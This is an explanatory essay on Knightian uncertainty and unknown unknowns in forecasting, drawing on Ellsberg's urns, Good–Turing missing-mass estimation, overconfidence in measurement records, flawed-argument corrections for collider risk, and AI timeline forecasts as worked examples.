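# Knightian uncertainty in forecasting: unknown unknowns and whether their direction can be estimated

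## What separates known unknowns from unknown unknowns

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which no well-founded numerical probability is available. The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), distinguished it from risk, which people can measure, as an insurer measures the chance of fire. In newer terms used by forecasters, a known unknown is a factor that the forecaster has identified but whose value is uncertain. An unknown unknown is a factor that affects the outcome but that the forecaster has not identified. Economists and philosophers call not having conceived of a possibility "unawareness", and some have built formal models of it.

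### Both kinds in one forecast

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, described a simple way to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that current uplift was 2x, guessed that the amount above 1 doubles every 5 months, and assumed that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of spring 2028.

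Each of these inputs is a known unknown. A study by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, gave a figure of 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound on current uplift. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4x. By simple arithmetic, with the other two inputs held fixed, the date moves to spring 2030 if uplift is now 1.04x and to autumn 2027 if it is 4x. The forecaster can therefore anticipate a spread of more than two years from this one parameter.

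Forecasters also know about some factors that they leave out of the calculation. The group assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any government slowdown. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives ranges for most of its eight parameters and lists factors it omits, such as feedback from the wider economy into AI progress. Factors that are named but omitted are still known unknowns, and forecasters can adjust for them outside the model.

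Unknown unknowns are harder to illustrate, because any example has to be one that somebody has since discovered. One comes from the model that the AI Futures Project published with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, which assumed that exponential growth in software efficiency never got harder to sustain. The modellers had not realised they were assuming this, and nobody could have put an error bar on the assumption at the time because nobody was treating it as a quantity. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports the mistake and presents a replacement model. Fixing the mistake, along with lowering estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research (about half of that second change came from a bug), pushed the forecast date of a "superhuman coder" back by roughly two years.

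Forecasters try to allow for unknown unknowns in advance. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead listed several factors that the group's full model does not consider, ending with "other unknown unknowns". He then cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

Much of what follows depends on two summary numbers for a forecast of this kind, the median and the mean. The median is the date with half the probability on either side of it. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The last tenth of that distribution starts more than fifty years after the median, which is enough to put the mean at least two years later than the median. If a forecaster gives any probability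 to "never", there is no finite mean, while the median may hardly move. An omitted factor that acts only in the tail can therefore change the mean a great deal with very little effect on the median.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight wanted to explain why profit exists. Under perfect competition, he argued, a firm can turn any loss whose frequency it knows into an ordinary cost. A champagne producer loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and charges for it in the price. Profit and loss must then come from something that firms cannot treat in this way, and to say what it is Knight sorted probability judgments by the grounds that people have for them:

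- *A priori* probability comes from calculation. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that a six has a chance of one in six, and would learn nothing by throwing it a few hundred thousand times.
- Statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can calculate from first principles how many buildings will burn in a region, but an insurer can group similar buildings and tabulate the fires.
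- An estimate has neither basis. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. He "figures" on the proposition as well as he can, but the decision is so unlike others that he has no set of similar cases to count.

The manufacturer will still feel more or less confident and may express this as a fraction, but Knight thought the fraction's resemblance to a real probability was misleading. He also admitted that there are "all gradations" between a homogeneous group of insured lives and a unique exercise of judgment, and that the pure extremes probably never occur.

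Knight described two ways to make an estimate more statistical, both of which forecasters now use. The first is to loosen the idea of similarity until there are past cases to count, for instance to find the share of all factory extensions that succeed, though Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on that figure. Forecasters now call these cases a reference class, meaning a set treated as similar enough to the present case to forecast from. The second is to count how often the same person's judgments proved correct across many situations. The modern term is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about seven times in ten. Knight believed that businesses constantly rely on this kind of record, mostly by intuition, when they choose managers and set their pay.

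By this standard, the AI forecasts above are close to pure estimates. METR calls the assumptions behind its parameters "basically educated guesses", and says that testing the model on earlier data is probably not feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. The error bars in such a model are themselves estimates in Knight's sense, even though they look like measured risk. There is also little evidence of how good forecasters' judgment is. When the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028, Lifland had set his own median later, at 2030, to allow for unknown unknowns, and by late 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. That counts in his favour, but one case can't show that his judgment is well calibrated.

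### How the phrase arose

The expression "unknown unknowns", which Knight did not use, appears occasionally in the 1950s and early 1960s and became common in American defence procurement by the end of the 1960s. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons systems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. That year Hudson Drake of the aerospace firm North American Rockwell argued, in a study for the industry's trade association, that contractors had to solve "unanticipated unknowns" as well as known ones. People in the trade soon shortened the phrase to "unk-unks". A later writer on aerospace gave the metal fatigue that brought down de Havilland Comet airliners in the 1950s as an example of an unknown unknown.

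The phrase "unknown unknowns" reached the public on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, about the lack of evidence that Iraq's government was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He later wrote that he had heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA.

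Engineers sometimes mixed Rumsfeld's categories with Knight's. A consultant testifying in 1979 to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining defined known unknowns as conditions that one can anticipate but cannot quantify from past experience. That definition combines having thought of a factor with lacking a probability for it, but one can occur without the other.

### Two distinctions, not one

Whether a forecaster has identified a factor is one matter. Whether anyone has a usable frequency for it is another. All four combinations occur:

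| | Usable frequency | No usable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor identified** | Champagne bottles that burst in the cellar | Whether one particular factory extension will pay |
| **Factor not identified** | Next year's house fires from causes that no insurer has listed | The unnoticed assumption in the *AI 2027* model |

People tend to overlook the lower left cell. Fire statistics include fires from every cause, even causes the actuary never thought of. An insurer can therefore charge the right premium without knowing how the next house will burn, provided that next year resembles the years in the tables. A forecaster who doesn't know the factors may still be able to estimate a probability, but can't reason from the factors themselves, for example to work out in advance which houses are most exposed to them.

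The upper right cell shows the opposite. Knight's manufacturer knows what he is unsure about, such as future demand and costs, but has no probabilities for it. On a plain reading, then, most of what Knight called uncertainty consists of known unknowns. Some scholars, such as Townsend et al. (2024), instead take his true uncertainty to concern what is possible or impossible at all, and statistical uncertainty to concern what is actual. Knight's book offers some support for this, since he remarks that so many factors influence a future situation that people make no real effort to take account of them all. But his worked examples fit the plain reading better.

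### Betting odds as an answer to Knight

Many Bayesians, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, deny that anything belongs in the right-hand column of the table. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that the degree of a belief is the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it, so a person who believes something to degree 1/3 would accept a bet on it at 2 to 1. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone who obeys his postulates for rational choice chooses as if guided by probabilities.

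Choices between bets can reveal a forecaster's probability without any statistics. In one such choice, a forecaster picks between a bet that pays $100 if an Automated Coder arrives before January 2030 and a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. The questioner raises the number of red balls until she no longer cares which bet she has. If that happens at 60, her probability is 60%. The same method can assign a probability to unknown unknowns, using a bet that pays if the outcome comes about through a route she has not written down. On this view, Knightian uncertainty is only risk for which nobody has yet elicited a probability. Knight partly conceded this when he said that a man who knows an urn holds red and black balls, but not how many of each, would in practice have to bet as though the chances were equal.

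Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist working on decisions under uncertainty, doubted that people do this. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, published in 1961, asks the reader to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The reader chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV:

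| Bet | Pays $100 on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | exactly 1/3 |
| II | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III, but no set of probabilities fits both preferences. Preferring I to II means treating red as more likely than black. Preferring IV to III means treating "black or yellow" as more likely than "red or yellow", and removing yellow from both sides makes black more likely than red. Because the two pairs differ only in what yellow pays, these preferences also break Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them.

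Ellsberg found the same pattern with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people had no preference between the colours in either urn, yet preferred the known urn whichever colour they were betting on. Seeing a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn made them a little less reluctant to bet on it, but did not change the pattern.

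Ellsberg questioned colleagues and acquaintances informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the postulates or said they would. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, thought it over and decided to go on violating them. Later experimental work is less favourable to Ellsberg. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the point at which subjects become indifferent between the risky and the ambiguous bets, and found aversion to ambiguity only as a secondary phenomenon. So the typical person may be closer than Ellsberg supposed to Knight's man who bets as if the chances were equal.

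A forecaster who gives a single probability seems to leave something out. Suppose someone gives red a 50% chance in both urns, then sees ten draws in a row come up red, with the ball put back each time. Her probability of red on the next draw is still 50% if the draws came from the known urn, but about 92% if they came from the unknown urn and she began by treating every mix as equally likely. A Bayesian can reply that the theory already covers this, because the 50% was only the average of her beliefs about the mix. That is a good reply when one can list the possible mixes and weight them. Ellsberg argued that even after the weighting, one still has to judge whether one's information is adequate to support any estimate. He called the quality being judged ambiguity, and expected to find it in the results of research and development, among other places. People now have much the same argument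 about whether to state the risk of an AI catastrophe as a number.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

One response to ambiguity is imprecise probability, which uses a range or set of probabilities where no single number is justified. Ellsberg describes such a set for his three-colour urn, in which red has probability 1/3, yellow has probability λ, and black has probability 2/3 − λ, where λ can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The right-hand column of the table above follows from these probabilities.

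The set also explains the puzzling choices. Suppose a person judges each bet by its worst expected payoff across the set. She takes bet I, which is worth $33, over bet II, which might be worth nothing. She also takes bet IV, which is worth $67, over bet III, which might be worth only $33. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this rule in 1989. A person who follows it is cautious and consistently applies one rule, although her choices violate Savage's postulates.

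Someone has to choose the end points of a probability range, and outside an urn problem that choice is another estimate. A range wide enough to be safe may also fail to settle any decision. And a range covers only the possibilities that someone has listed. Everyone knows that the ball from Ellsberg's urn will be red, black or yellow, so its colour is a known unknown, though one without a usable probability. A ball of a colour nobody had mentioned would be closer to an unknown unknown.

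### The weight and the content of "something else"

Forecasters usually allow for possibilities they haven't listed by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", which has a probability but doesn't specify what would happen. Adding a line such as "something else, 20%" keeps the listed possibilities from summing to 100%, so the forecaster doesn't treat the last one as proven once the others have failed.

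The trouble starts when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Take an invented case. AI progress has slowed, and an analyst puts 50% on a shortage of computing power, 30% on a shortage of training data and 20% on something else. She then learns that a company with plenty of computing power has slowed just as much. Say that this was 10% likely if computing power is the problem and 60% likely if data is. How likely was it if the cause is something else? She cannot work that out, because she has not said what the something else is, and the answer makes a large difference:

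| Hypothesis | Before | After, if the evidence was 10% likely under "something else" | After, if it was 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Training data | 30% | 72% | 44% |
| Something else | 20% | 8% | 44% |

In both columns, a data shortage is 3.6 times as probable as a shortage of computing power, because that ratio depends only on the two named hypotheses. An analyst with a catch-all can still compare the explanations on her list, but she can't say how probable any of them is without some view of the explanations that aren't on it.

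The same gap appears when a forecaster uses a catch-all to adjust a prediction. Halstead cut a forecast from 70% to 60% to account for both named factors and unknown unknowns, but suppose for simplicity that the whole cut was for unknown unknowns. Let w be the probability that something unlisted matters, and q the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if it does. The adjusted forecast is then (1 − w) × 70% + w × q. This gives 60% if w and q are both 20%, but also if both are 50%, in which case the forecaster trusts the model far less but expects milder surprises. If w is 20% and q is 90%, the adjustment raises the forecast to 74%.

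The size of the omitted part is w, and its direction depends on whether q is below or above 70%. Forecasters may learn a good deal from a record of past surprises about how often they leave out something important, but nothing about the direction of the next omission.

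## Estimating how much a forecast leaves out

Forecasters can estimate w, the chance that something they didn't list will matter, from a log of past surprises or from old forecasts whose outcomes they now know. If they also recorded which way each surprise moved the outcome, they can sometimes learn about the likely direction of future surprises. For an event with no such history, they have to judge how likely their own reasoning is to be wrong, and what would follow if it were.

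### Counting the surprises that have happened once

The Good–Turing estimator comes from work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), biologists need the missing mass to work out how many more genomes they must sequence to explain a given share of genetic variation.

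Suppose an engineering firm has logged 60 schedule surprises and written down a cause for each. Some causes, such as late deliveries, recur, but 12 have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next surprise will have a cause not yet in the log is 12/60, or 20%.

The number of causes seen only once gives an estimate of the chance that the next surprise will have a new cause. If we remove one of the 60 surprises at random, the chance that its cause doesn't appear among the other 59 is 12 in 60, because 12 of the surprises had causes that appeared only once. If the next surprise arises in the same way as the earlier ones, it is in the same position as the one we removed, so its cause has about the same chance of being new.

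This estimate runs slightly high because it gives the chance of something new after 59 surprises, not 60. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and that the average squared error is at worst about 0.61/n. With 60 observations, the typical error is up to 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be 10% or 30%.

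The 20% applies to each surprise, not to each project. If the firm's next project has three surprises, the chance that at least one has a cause outside the log is about 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

The firm can also use the log to estimate whether unseen causes tend to delay work or bring it forward. Suppose that 10 of the 12 causes seen once were delays and the other 2 brought work forward. The argument about removing a surprise also applies to each type of cause separately, provided that each cause always pushes the same way. The chance that the next surprise comes from an unseen delaying cause is then 10/60, or about 17%, and from an unseen accelerating one 2/60, or about 3%. If causes seen once were equally likely to be either type, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time, so the firm has some evidence about the direction of causes that nobody has yet thought of.

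The 3% is a rough estimate because it rests on only two events, and the count could easily have been zero or four. The log may also contain too few good surprises, because people investigate a part that arrives a month late but tend not to record one that arrives a month early. The estimator also counts surprises without weighting them by size. Ten delays of a week each matter less than one discovery that saves a year, so the firm would need to know the size of each surprise as well as its direction to calculate the net effect.

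All of this assumes that the observations and the next case are random draws from the same distribution. If the firm kept its log while building bridges and now takes on a nuclear reactor, 12/60 is still a sensible figure for the next bridge but could be far too low for the reactor.

The estimate also depends on how finely the firm sorts its causes. If it describes every surprise in enough detail, all 60 will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. If it files them under five broad headings such as "staff" and "suppliers", probably no heading will have exactly one entry and the estimate will be zero. A reasonable rule is to treat two surprises as the same kind if the same preparation would have dealt with both, but the firm has to settle on a rule before it starts counting.

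Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass is guaranteed to become accurate relative to the mass's own size, however much data is collected. This hardly matters for schedules but matters a great deal for catastrophes, because an error of even one percentage point is far larger than the difference between a risk of one in 1,000 and one in a million.

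### Widening error bars by past overconfidence

Many forecasts and measurements come with an interval. If 95% intervals account for everything that matters, they should contain the true value 95% of the time, and any shortfall is a rough measure of what they leave out.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, gives an example of how an interval can miss the true value. For the first five years that physicists ran LEP, a large particle collider, nobody realised that local trains were affecting their measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Current leaked from an electric railway line, flowed through the vacuum pipe and changed the collider's magnetic field.

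In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones, and counted how often the new value fell outside the old 98% interval. They called this share the surprise index. It should be 2%, but it varied between about 10% and 40%, according to the summary by Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

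Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, extended the exercise to other measurements and then to forecasts. He divided each error by the standard deviation stated with the original estimate. For example, the recommended mass of the electron in 1961 was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a stated error of 0.000007. The value recommended in 1990 was higher by 3.3 times that error. If errors followed a normal distribution, about 5% would exceed two standard deviations, but 15 to 30% did in Shlyakhter's three sets of physical measurements. About 5% exceeded four standard deviations, roughly 700 times as many as a normal distribution predicts.

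Forecasts did worse. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections made in 1973 with the figures for 1985, and US government energy projections made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 with the outcomes in 1990. In the model he fitted to these data, the chance of a forecast missing by more than two standard deviations is almost 50%. The energy forecasts became more accurate as 1990 approached, but the forecasters also narrowed their ranges, so they stayed about as overconfident.

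Bailey's study is much larger, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. He checked whether each pair of measurements of the same quantity differed by more than their combined uncertainty allowed.

| Data | What counts as a miss | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants (Henrion and Fischhoff) | Later value outside the 98% interval | 2% | about 10–40% |
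| Particle and nuclear measurements (Shlyakhter) | Later value over 2 standard deviations away | 5% | 15–30% |
| Population and energy projections (Shlyakhter) | Outcome over 2 standard deviations away | 5% | almost 50%, in the fitted model |
| Measurements in several sciences (Bailey) | Two measurements over 2 combined standard deviations apart | 5% | 9–35% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Bailey measures disagreement between pairs of results rather than distance from the truth. Two laboratories can agree because they share a mistake. He found signs of this in physics, where measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart. Pairs disagreed most in the comparisons between laboratories, where nobody knew what answer to expect. In those comparisons, 12% of pairs differed by more than five standard deviations, compared with fewer than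 one in a million under a normal distribution.

The population and energy forecasters didn't say how likely the truth was to fall between their high and low estimates. To calculate the figure for projections, Shlyakhter assumed they meant 68%. If they meant less, the figure overstates their overconfidence. But it probably also leaves out some of the worst misses, because he excluded any error of ten standard deviations or more, which left only 114 of 164 countries in the population data.

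A forecaster can use such records to correct a new interval. Shlyakhter's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect old forecasts of a similar kind, with their stated uncertainties and the values that later emerged.
2. Divide each error by the stated standard deviation.
3. Find how often the result exceeds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and choose the curve that fits best from a family that he supplies.
4. Stretch the new interval to match that curve.

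The family of curves is derived by assuming that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, where t is at least 1 and varies from case to case. Averaging over the possible values of t gives a distribution with far more large misses than a normal distribution. The parameter u controls how widely t varies, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter interpret it loosely as the ratio of unsuspected errors to the errors the forecaster has accounted for. A u of 0 gives the normal distribution. Shlyakhter found that a u of about 1 fitted physical measurements and a u of about 3 fitted population and energy projections.

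Suppose an analyst expects energy demand of 100 units and gives a 95% range of 90 to 110. With a u of 1, the range has to extend 3.8 standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96, which makes it about 81 to 119. With a u of 3, Shlyakhter's approximate formula gives about 8 standard deviations, or a range of roughly 59 to 141. This is about four times as wide as the original range, and all of the extra width comes from the forecasting record, so nobody has to identify the omitted factors.

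Some of that extra width comes from known factors whose effects the forecasters underestimated, rather than from unknown unknowns, and the record doesn't separate the two. People are overconfident even about simple facts that they can look up afterwards. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people give 98% ranges for such facts, typically 20 to 45% of the true values fall outside them. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident too.

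Forecasters also differ in how much correction they need. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that weather forecasters are well calibrated on rain and daily temperatures, since they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Doubling the width of their intervals would make their calibration worse. The same institution can also need different corrections for different tasks. In Bailey's data, six experienced national laboratories had close to normally distributed errors when they compared physical standards such as length and mass, but far more large disagreements when they measured things like the mercury in salmon.

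The analyst therefore has to decide which record her forecast resembles, and in the energy example that choice determines whether she doubles or quadruples the range. Shlyakhter wrote that usually only partly relevant data are available, and that data on past misunderstandings cannot prevent a new one if the situation differs significantly. He wanted analysts to work out the uncertainty in the usual way first and then apply the correction openly, so that anyone who disagreed could undo it.

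The standard correction also ignores the direction of past errors, because it uses only their size. It widens the interval equally on both sides, though even that can change the chance that a quantity passes some threshold. Shlyakhter found that separate curves for positive and negative errors fit the data better. With enough past errors that are mostly in one direction, as they are for projects that overrun, an analyst could widen one side of the interval more than the other.

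### Allowing for a flawed argument

Some forecasts give a single probability for an event that has never happened. When physicists calculated the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, they had no earlier disasters to count and no interval to stretch. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction for this situation. They pointed out that a report which puts the risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the condition that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be "the argument is sound". Then:

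P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

This has the same form as the adjustment to Halstead's forecast, with P(not-A) in place of w and P(X|not-A) in place of q. But here the calculated risk is tiny, so the second term can easily be larger than the first.

Suppose that the calculated risk is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in 10,000 if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility of a flaw contributes one in 1,000 times one in 10,000, or one in ten million. The total is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

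How often are arguments flawed? Ord and colleagues looked for evidence in the rate at which journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical model put it at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Since an argument can be wrong without anyone retracting it, they treat this as a lower bound. An argument can also fail at several levels:

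- The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- The model can leave something out. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.
- The underlying theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew about radioactive decay, which generates more heat.

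Only some of these are unknown unknowns. Radioactivity was one for Kelvin, whereas mixing up units is a mistake. The formula covers both, so it is useful as a safety margin but less useful for identifying what kind of thing is missing.

Long arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York used around 30 steps to put the risk from one type of disaster below about one in 500 million per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The analysis relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety,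 because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

What happened next is less often mentioned, and I think it counts against reading too much into the discovery of a flaw. <br>

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, a tighter bound than the one they had questioned. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and P(X|not-A) may be very small.

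That term is the hardest one to estimate. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to show how much depends on it. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and 6.5 billion people are alive, the product of P(not-A) and P(X|not-A) must be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, but they offered no argument for a higher one and admitted that people have very little idea what the value should be.

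The formula can still show when a calculated probability is too small to affect the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the LHC's safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster. Even if the chance of a flaw in the analysis were one in a billion, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is 22 orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

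Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it. When the calculated risk is extremely low, however, almost any value of P(X|not-A) will be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. Likewise, doubt lowers an estimate that is extremely high. For a forecast nearer the middle, such as Halstead's, the direction again depends on q.

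Adding independent arguments makes it less likely that a flaw in one of them will undermine a forecast. The LHC's safety analysis argued that black holes would evaporate almost at once, and that even stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires. It added that if both arguments failed, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars would still rule out rapid destruction of the Earth. If three arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a billion. But arguments by the same people about the same physics share assumptions, so the true chance of all three failing would be higher.

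### Events without precedent

Neither the Good–Turing estimator nor widening error bars works for the chance that an unprecedented technology causes a global catastrophe. With no past cases, the Good–Turing estimator gives 0/0, which is undefined. After one case it gives 1/1, or 100%, because the only kind seen so far has appeared once. Widening error bars fails because no earlier forecasts of the event can yet be checked against outcomes, and a yes-or-no event has no interval to widen.

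A forecaster can recover some data by defining similarity more loosely, as Knight described, and counting surprises from earlier technologies. But both methods require the new case to resemble the old ones, and people disagree about whether an unprecedented event does.

The flawed-argument formula needs no past cases, so a forecaster can always apply it, but she has to supply the inputs herself. Retractions and known mistakes give her some idea of how often arguments fail. They tell her almost nothing about how dangerous the world is when this particular argument fails. With a calculated risk of one in a billion and a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the answer follows her guess almost exactly:

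| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an unforeseen anthropogenic risk, meaning a human-made danger that nobody has yet identified, will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. His estimate for all existential risks together was 1 in 6. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes, these are personal estimates, and Ord warned readers that they show only the right order of magnitude, so 1 in 30 could mean anything from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

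Ord supports the figure by arguing that if someone had asked scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of the ones that now worry people, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He adds that people have not slowed down in discovering or creating new risks, and that humanity's power is still growing.

This is good evidence that today's list is incomplete, so w should be high. It is much weaker evidence about q, the chance that an unlisted danger ends in catastrophe. None of the dangers that the scientists of 1930 would have missed has caused an existential catastrophe. That record fits a risk of 1 in 30 per century, but it fits 1 in 3,000 about as well. It also has the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider analysis, since nobody would be left to study the record if humanity had died out.

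## What it means for omitted factors to have a direction

People who allow for unknown unknowns often expect them to push the outcome in a particular direction. An engineer expects surprises to cause delay, and a safety analyst expects them to raise the risk. But a forecaster can never expect surprises to push her own best estimate one way, because that estimate should already include anything she expects. This rules out less than it seems to.

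### The symmetry argument

Suppose an analyst predicts that a technology will arrive in 10 years. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that she has overlooked an obstacle. If she looks for one and finds it, she will raise her estimate to 15 years, and if she finds nothing, she will keep it at 10. Her expected estimate after looking is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 years, so she has no good reason to say 10 now.

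Once she moves her estimate to 12 years, she no longer expects, on average, to change it in either direction when she learns whether the obstacle exists. There is a 40% chance that she finds one and moves her estimate 3 years later, and a 60% chance that she finds none and moves it 2 years earlier. Multiplied by its probability, each change is 1.2 years, so the two cancel.

This is a case of the law of iterated expectations: today's estimate equals the average of the estimates one might hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of holding each. For probabilities the proof is short. Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence that may or may not turn up. Then:

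P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The first line holds because H, if it comes true, does so either with E or without it. The second follows from the definition of conditional probability. A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule will tomorrow assign H a probability of P(H|E) if she sees the evidence and P(H|not-E) if she doesn't. The right-hand side of the second line is therefore the expected value of tomorrow's probability.

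Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this derivation in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and concludes that expecting to encounter evidence should not by itself shift one's beliefs. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who complained in 1631 that witch-hunters treated both a prisoner's fear and her lack of fear as proof of guilt. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she delays her predicted date whenever a project hits trouble, and also delays it whenever the project runs smoothly because she thinks trouble must be coming.

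Philosophers discuss a close relative of this law as the Reflection principle, which Maher (1992) credits to Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, states it roughly as the requirement that a person's credence, or degree of belief, should equal her expected future credence. One argument for it appeals to accuracy. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 50% today, but she is certain that next week it will be either 20% or 35%. She can already see that 30% is closer than 50% to both. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) describes how this criticism of her 50% credence, with a standard kind of distance measure, leads to the Reflection principle.

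The symmetry argument applies to a forecaster's final estimate, after she has allowed for everything she can, and not to a model's output. When Halstead cut the AI Futures Project's 70% to 60%, he was judging that the factors missing from the model made an Automated Coder by January 2030 less likely on balance. This is coherent because the 70% was the model's figure, not his own belief. But after making the cut, he can't also expect unknown unknowns to lower the 60%. Any claim about the direction of omitted factors therefore needs a starting figure, such as a model's output or a first guess.

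### Predictable revisions

The law concerns the average revision, which can be zero even when one direction is far more likely than the other. A 1% forecast may have a 99% chance of falling to 0.505% and a 1% chance of jumping to 50%. The expected future forecast is then 0.99 × 0.505% + 0.01 × 50%, which is still 1% after rounding. So the forecaster can be almost sure that her next revision will be downwards and still have no reason to lower her forecast now.

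Surprises can follow the same pattern. An engineer might expect most surprises to be small delays and a few to be breakthroughs that would save years. If she has allowed for both correctly, she will usually move her forecast date later and occasionally move it much earlier.

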